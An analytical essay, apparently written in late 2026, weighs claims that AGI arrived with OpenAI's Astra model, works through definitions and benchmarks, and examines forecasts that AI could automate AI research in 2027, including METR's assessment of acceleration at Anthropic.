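OpenAI itself did not declare that AGI had arrived. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that the launch page calls Astra the company's most intelligent and aligned model but does not call it AGI. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI at best "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

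Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which is a weaker claim than saying that Astra is AGI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares the AGI era to the smartphone era, which could begin with a phone that lacked most of the features of later phones. The claim is hard to disprove because an era can begin before any machine qualifies as AGI.

Huang said without qualification that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang has a financial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He could still be right, but he offered no evidence that might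 outweigh that interest. He had been more specific in March, when he claimed that AI had met a test for AGI proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, which was whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company (Fortune, 2026).

### Who would decide

Until recently, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, its main partner, but Microsoft would have had no commercial rights to AGI or anything after it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from 2019 onward.

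OpenAI could at first trigger the AGI clause on its own, according to TechRadar, although a 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to the $100 billion profit threshold. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

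The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, and Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, the panel would have had to examine the evidence, but by September no contract required anyone to do so.

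### The charter's definition, term by term

The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of this wording leaves something open.

Astra is clearly more autonomous than earlier models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step workflows, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. But "highly autonomous" is a generous description of a system that scores below 50% on such workflows, because an employer who couldn't tell which ones had failed would have to check them all.

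A claim that a system can "outperform" humans requires a comparison with them. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks in real software, but an employer can't tell from that score alone whether a professional would have done better. OpenAI did compare speeds in one case, claiming that Astra took under three minutes to finish a job search that would take a person five hours. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. An employer would consider work of equal quality at a hundred times the speed a better performance, even if Goertzel sees no new ability in it.

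"Most" depends on what one counts. Imagine an economy of 100 workers:

- 30 bookkeepers earn $50,000 each, and an AI is better at everything they do.
- 20 lawyers earn $150,000 each, and the AI is better at tasks that take up 80% of their time.
- 50 builders earn $60,000 each, and the AI is better at 10% of their work, mainly the paperwork.

| What is counted | Desk jobs only | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
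| Working time on tasks the AI does better | 92% | 51% |
| Wages paid for that time | 87% | 56% |
| Jobs the AI does better in full | 60% | 30% |
| Wages paid for those jobs | 33% | 20% |

The same AI outperforms people at "most" work by five of these counts but not by the other three. Ben Mann's test, whether an AI could be hired for half of all jobs weighted by money, is similar to the count in the bottom row. The charter does not exclude physical work, so the column for all jobs reflects the more natural reading.

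"Economically valuable" also needs a date, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose the AI took over all the bookkeeping and the price of bookkeeping fell almost to zero. Bookkeeping would then drop out of the wage total, and the tasks the AI can do would fall from 56% to 45% of wages across all jobs, although its abilities hadn't changed. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids a similar problem by comparing AI with professionals as they performed in 2025.

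Astra almost certainly falls short if the test counts whole jobs and includes physical work, since it would have to outperform cooks, nurses and builders. It might already pass if the test counts only desk work and measures time spent on separate tasks, but showing this would require evidence about real work, which benchmark scores don't provide. Bauschard likewise sees no public evidence yet that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work, and he calls it "proto-AGI".

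### Benchmark scores and finished work

Two measures from autumn 2025 show how much results depend on the standard of success. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 real freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

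The scores are too old to apply to Astra, and part of the gap comes from the different kinds of work. In GDPval, the AI gets a bounded task with the necessary files, while a freelance project may take many hours and several types of software. The gap also reflects the different questions evaluators were asked. An expert can prefer an AI's report to a colleague's and still want to correct it before sending it out, but a client who has paid for a finished animation cannot use one that is nearly finished.

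A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, applied the stricter standard to his own job, counting a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice. One post written by AI had so many problems that he would rather have started again. He gave AI a 5% chance of writing a post to this standard by the end of 2026, with two rounds of comments from his colleagues, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved part of an article from Google Docs to the website Substack but made mistakes in the footnotes. These tests involve one person's job and software older than Astra, so they can't support a general estimate. But they do show how a job can survive after AI has learned most of its tasks, since someone still has to correct the AI's mistakes.

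The closest thing to a client's verdict on Astra is a testimonial from Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Grupen as saying that Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer". Grupen is a knowledgeable customer, but OpenAI chose the quotation for its own announcement, and the quotation includes no figure for how much of Astra's work was accepted.

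Brockman describes a better example in the Stratechery interview. OpenAI used one of its models to improve the design of its Jalapeño chip. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep making changes instead of studying the ones it had already made. They could do this because software could verify that each change was correct. Few jobs have such a check, and a hospital manager, for example, can't run a program to find out whether a new rota is fair.

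### Astra and the older tests of AGI

The AGI Society compared the evidence for Astra with a long list of tests researchers have proposed. The strongest direct evidence is ARC Prize's independent result on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Astra also scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

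The society found evidence only from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest ideas, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its survey also includes the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test, which no score on a computer benchmark can replace.

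The society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's achievements. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. If independent experts confirm the proof, it will be impressive evidence about OpenAI's research, but only part of that evidence will concern Astra.

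### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, answered Huang with another list. It came from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that AI systems doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

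| Task | Who can do it | Evidence in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adults | No direct test found |
| Answer questions about new novels, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults | No direct test found |
| Write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | No direct test found |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Ordinary adults | Strong ARC-AGI-3 results, but on small, turn-based games |
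| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Harvey's testimonial, with no error rate |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Experts | Coding benchmarks, which set different tasks |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The best humans | No direct test found |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The best humans | No direct test found |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The best humans | The Navier–Stokes proof, still under scrutiny and from another model |
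| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | The best humans | Astra's work on that proof, although the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |

The judges, whom both men must approve, will decide what was feasible by the end of 2027. They can allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

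If AI succeeds at eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. This is only a rough guide to his confidence, because both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. In an undated copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

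Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. That may be fair if "reliably" means almost never making a mistake. But the threshold is a poor test of whether AGI has arrived, because almost every person alive would fail it. Only six of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, so a system must also do at least two that only the best humans can do. Even if it can convert proofs, it must still produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery.

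*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The terms of the bet support this objection. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be evidence *for* generality, which does not make failure evidence against it. Marcus's other complaint, that Huang declared victory without saying what he meant, is stronger.

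### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas gives his reasons in Musser's article. Like Morris and colleagues, he separates generality from performance, and he considers the first large language models clumsy but general. Developers trained those models only to predict the next word, but doing that well required knowledge about the world, and the models could then do things nobody had trained them to do. Users were no longer limited to a fixed list of tasks.

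One objection is that language and general intelligence are separate in humans, since people who lose the ability to use language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning in this way. The models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

This is the best version of the argument, because it doesn't depend on Astra or on any benchmark record. But if a clumsy attempt at almost anything is enough, AGI arrived without replacing many workers, and an employer or government learns little from the announcement. Forrester accepts something like this when it describes today's AGI as barely competent. Huang makes a much bigger claim in the post, that AGI arrived with one new model, but by Agüera y Arcas's standard it arrived years before Astra.

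In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to such claims by arguing that high benchmark scores are not the same as real-world flexibility. This counts heavily against a claim based on Astra's scores. It counts less against Agüera y Arcas, whose evidence is the range of things people can ask a model to do, although the three critics could fairly ask how many of those things it does well enough to rely on.

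Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, how well a system adapts to new problems. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for something general. According to Musser, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less material than a person reads, whereas current models need much of the internet. A model could do every desk job and still fall short of Bach's standard, so better evidence about paid work would not settle his disagreement with Huang.

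AGI before the end of 2030 is already certain by Agüera y Arcas's definition. Neither Brockman nor Huang has given a probability for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

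## The AI Futures forecast of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI will probably be able to take over AI research from people during 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all desk work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. The LEAP panel's median year for a comparable system was 2050. Much of the difference probably comes from disagreement about whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.

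### From automated coding to all desk work

The AI Futures Project's forecast uses three milestones. An automated coder can replace all of an AI company's human programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of the research, including deciding what to try. Roughly, SAR exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate all white-collar work. Only TED-AI resembles AGI, and it doesn't need a body. Whether fast software progress would soon lead to capable robots is a separate question.

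The argument for an early date rests on a feedback loop. Models that write code and run experiments help researchers find improvements sooner. Those improvements go into the next model, which speeds up research further. Once a company has SAR, it can run many copies at once, and human working hours no longer limit its research. It can then direct that research at whatever desk work AI still does badly.

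AI that speeds up AI research doesn't guarantee runaway progress, because improvements also get harder to find. Suppose each generation of models takes twice as much research as the one before. If each generation also triples the speed of research, the next one arrives in two thirds of the time. If each generation makes research only 50% faster, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows even though AI is helping. Forecasters therefore need to know how much AI is speeding up research now and how quickly that effect is growing.

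### METR's study inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had little besides companies' own statements to go on. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys and internal documents, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

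The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given an estimate of 1.7 times, which rose when METR added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

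Drawing on more than the index, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attribute perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty, and think other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told them that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that this would soon change.

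METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing its training compute any faster. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. METR lists an unusually slow start, from 2023 to 2025, as a reason its estimate could be too high.

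A fourth possible explanation, a new kind of model, is less convincing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But companies introduced these models during METR's baseline period, so their introduction doesn't easily explain why progress doubled afterwards.

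Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

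METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is evidence that Anthropic was not exaggerating its progress, as one might suspect of a company about to sell shares to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

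### Why 1.7 times is a large number

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as in the past. METR's published figures give about the same number. If AI caused 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Using METR's rounder figure of 2 and dividing the growth multiplicatively gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. With AI's share fixed at 80%, the first method turns METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 into roughly 1.2 to 2.6.

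A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of past progress came from bigger training runs, which AI has not sped up. The other half then has to contribute 2.4 times as much, or 1.2 instead of 0.5. Suppose also that researchers share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, so that this contribution grows only with the square root of their output. Their output would have to rise by a factor of 2.4², or nearly six.

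The figure surprised the forecasters. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are usually the earliest in the group, put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. Even in his version of the group's model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 was less than 4%. By November, all of the forecasters expected SAR in 2027. They also calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, which many readers considered extreme.

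### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues use several simple extrapolations and one full model to estimate when SAR will arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
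| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop that needs only better software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments worth running. The first method assumes that AI's taste improves in a straight line as general progress continues at its recent speed. Its later date allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. Lifland and colleagues think the method is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out any further speedup from AI.

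The labour uplift method extrapolates exponential growth in self-reported productivity. It gives the latest date, although Lifland and colleagues warn that people may overstate how much AI helps them. The automation method extrapolates from a graph Anthropic published of how much of its research AI handles and how independently. Zvi quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

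If AI barely affected research speed for years and then raised it sharply within a few ECI points, each point must now add more uplift than earlier points did. Lifland and colleagues extend this growth in a straight line and get December 2027 if staff reports of past productivity are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, the recent rise was steeper and the date moves up to July 2027.

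A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, which puts SAR sometime in 2027. The prediction holds only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more computing power, which is a large part of what the forecasters need to establish.

The sixth method uses the group's existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, which helps explain the very early date. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date became later, because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the futures that remained.

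The filtering treats METR's estimate as correct, but a forecaster who trusted the August model should have doubted it. Suppose the prior chance of a speed-up this large was 4%, and METR was ten times as likely to report one if it was real as if it was not. Given METR's report, the chance that it was real would then be 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.96), or about 29%. The forecasters evidently decided that their model had been wrong and looked for reasons, without reaching a strong conclusion. That may well be the right response, but it gives little reason to trust the same model's date of February 2027.

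The methods also share much of their evidence, since most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or AI researchers' reports about their own work. Six similar dates are therefore much weaker support than six independent measurements would be, and an unusual year at one company could have moved most of them.

### How to measure a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, provides evidence from outside the companies. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR built it from three sets of software tasks, ranging from steps a person can finish in a second to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

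For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*. It can be written as:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.58. On the same curve, the horizon would be about seven minutes at 90% success and two minutes at 95%.

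This is why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to headlines about the 50% figure. He points out that the figure is little evidence of reliability and covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the tasks and the small, unrepresentative group of people who supplied the human times. Mistakes in the tasks rarely carry a penalty, and none of the tasks require working with other agents. METR acknowledges these differences from real work.

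METR is also running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. Requiring 95% success would leave more room for improvement, as Marcus says, but small defects in the test would matter much more. For example, no model can reach 99% if one task in 50 has a faulty scorer.

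On 20 November, ten days after the AI Futures forecast, METR published an update on publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. A test with too few hard tasks can hide an acceleration or show an apparent jump that comes from a handful of lucky successes.

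### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Companies' records of real work don't suffer from the shortage of hard tasks. In September OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates from January to July on internal research tasks of different lengths. It released a longer series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

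Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these times with predictions from the models' ECI scores, using a rule that the METR horizon doubles with every five points. The predictions are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario's prediction was more than 100 times too long.

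Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, Naam would still have to explain a gap of three to four times by the messiness of real work.

Faulty tasks can also lower the measured horizon. If 15% of the requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.5, that would shrink the measured 80% horizon more than tenfold. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But an estimate this sensitive could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

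A large gap would not by itself rule out an early date. As Naam says, even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, AI would close a gap of that size in a little over two years, and a factor of 33 in 20 months. That delay would move SAR past 2027, but not past 2030.

His evidence about growth is therefore more damaging. From June to October, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during those months, with large gains on benchmarks, so a lack of better models can hardly explain the slow growth. If this continued, the gap would keep widening, and AI would not catch up after a fixed delay.

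However, the record covers only four months at one company. People may also give an AI harder work as it improves. A researcher who once asked for a 15-minute data-cleaning script might now ask for a 15-minute diagnosis of a failed training run. The success rate at that task length would then stay flat even as the AI got better. Testing this would require giving the same set of real tasks to successive models.

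METR's finding and Naam's can both be true. An assistant that fails at one in five short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher starts several attempts at once, notices the failures and keeps the good results. That would fit what Anthropic staff told METR about AI mostly assisting people. But SAR has to work without the researcher. Naam's data are direct evidence about whether AI can do that, while METR's public measurement mainly shows how fast assisted research is going. Getting from assisted research to SAR in a year would require AI's reliability on messy tasks to improve much faster than OpenAI's figures show.

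### Whether researchers know how much AI helps them

People have misjudged their own speed before. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

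That result is out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. METR (2026) ran a follow-up trial, but more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial probably makes AI look less useful than it is, because it lost the people who benefit most. Lower pay may also have changed who took part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once were hard to time. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026.

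In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

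Anthropic employees' own estimates are much higher. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic researchers estimated a median productivity gain of two times with Opus 4.6 and an average gain of four times with Mythos Preview, though he doubts the absolute sizes. By October, employees in informal Slack polls estimated a gain of about 12 times from the newest internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain isn't the same as a company's.

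If AI makes 60% of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 45% of the original time (0.4 + 0.05), so the worker is 2.2 times as fast. People who think mainly of the tasks AI handles well will report a 12-fold speedup.

Counts of code raise the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that researchers more than doubled their effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

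None of this affects METR's figure of 1.9, which comes from benchmark scores, but it does affect how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. Exaggeration would also have a limited effect on the labour uplift forecast. If staff always overstated their gains by a factor of four, correcting for it would delay the forecast date by two doubling times, not by decades. An exaggeration that grows over time would distort the forecast more, because it would make the trend look too steep.

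### Judgment and computing power

An AI could do all the coding and still slow research down by choosing poor experiments. METR tested something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared what people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement. People spent about $2,500 on labour for each 1% gain in speed, and most of their time went on ideas that failed. METR based this on two contributors' recollections and an AI's estimates, so it is very rough.

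Six models then had up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimized record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. An AI was better value than a person only on budgets of $3,300 at most. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas could go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

These results fit poorly with the filtered AI Futures model, in which AI typically matched a median researcher's taste by September. But the AI models tested were from before September, and finding another 1% after 78 records would be hard for anyone. Anthropic accepts that current training methods may never produce good research taste. It argues, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that big new ideas such as the Transformer come years apart and that routine work makes up most of the progress in between.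 It expects the acceleration to compound even with people still supplying the judgment.

This reply supports continued fast progress better than it supports SAR. A company whose AI does everything except choose the experiments would still keep its human researchers, and they would limit its speed however quickly the AI did the rest.

Computing power could be another limit. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas still have to test them, and each experiment uses chips that a company could use for something else. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. This finding makes a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, but it is weak evidence about later years.

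### A forecast that assumes no slowdown

Lifland and colleagues don't want their forecast to come true. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make a SAR safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder proposal on 12 September, when he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed.

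Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The statement says society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The delay a slowdown would cause to SAR depends on what the slowdown restricts. Suppose SAR was 18 months of progress away in November 2026 at the historical pace. At 1.7 times that pace, it would arrive after about 10.6 months, in late September 2027. A complete six-month pause would move it to March 2028, or somewhat earlier if companies kept buying chips and developing ideas. An agreement that held progress to the historical pace would move it to May 2028 without stopping work. Delaying only public releases might not delay SAR at all, because a company could have SAR internally before giving customers access.

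A pause at one company would have less effect, since the forecast concerns the first SAR anywhere and a competitor a few months behind would then build it first. Even an industry-wide agreement might not cover every country, or might end once members suspected one another of cheating.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to judge. If governments impose a long pause and 2027 ends without SAR, nobody will know whether the forecasters were right. If companies only delay a few training runs, people will argue over whether that was "substantial". It would help to define the slowdown in advance, for example as a specific limit on training that lasts a specific number of months.

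If nobody slows development, a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 implies at least the same chance by the end of 2030. If a substantial slowdown were 40% likely and ruled out TED-AI until after 2030, that minimum would fall to 21–39%. Naam's evidence on growth is a good reason to doubt the 2027 dates, but TED-AI could be delayed by two years and still arrive before the end of 2030.

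## Robots in 2026: measured success at household and factory tasks

The AI Futures forecast covers only desk work. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, the date also depends on robots, and several organisations published counts of how often robots succeeded and failed in 2026. In September the California company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of their attempts at household chores in 30 homes that were new to them. In November the best of nine general language models succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid, but none of the nine got any laundry into a washing machine.

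### Two ways to put a dish in a rack

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. To train one, people usually perform a task many times, for example by steering a robot remotely, while a computer records the images and the movements. Training adjusts the network until its output for a given image resembles what the person did.

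Suppose a robot is told to "put the plate in the rack", and nobody has written a rule for how to hold a plate. Its cameras capture an image of the plate on a table, and its network outputs a short burst of movement that brings the robot's hand closer to the plate. The robot makes the movement, the cameras capture a new image, and the network outputs the next burst, until the plate is in the rack.

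Most such systems have layers that work at different speeds. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. The next version adds a third network for balance and natural motion, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

A general language model can also control a robot, even without training on robot data. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. SayCan's language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant getting a rag and going to the spill, but it needed other software to carry out each step. GPT-6 Astra can itself specify the exact positions a gripper should move to.

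A language model putting away the same plate receives a camera image and estimates where the plate and the rack are. It writes a short program that walks the robot to the table and moves its hands to the plate. It then runs the program, checks a new image and writes a correction if the plate has moved. A separate controller keeps the robot upright, so the model doesn't need to calculate how to shift the robot's weight.

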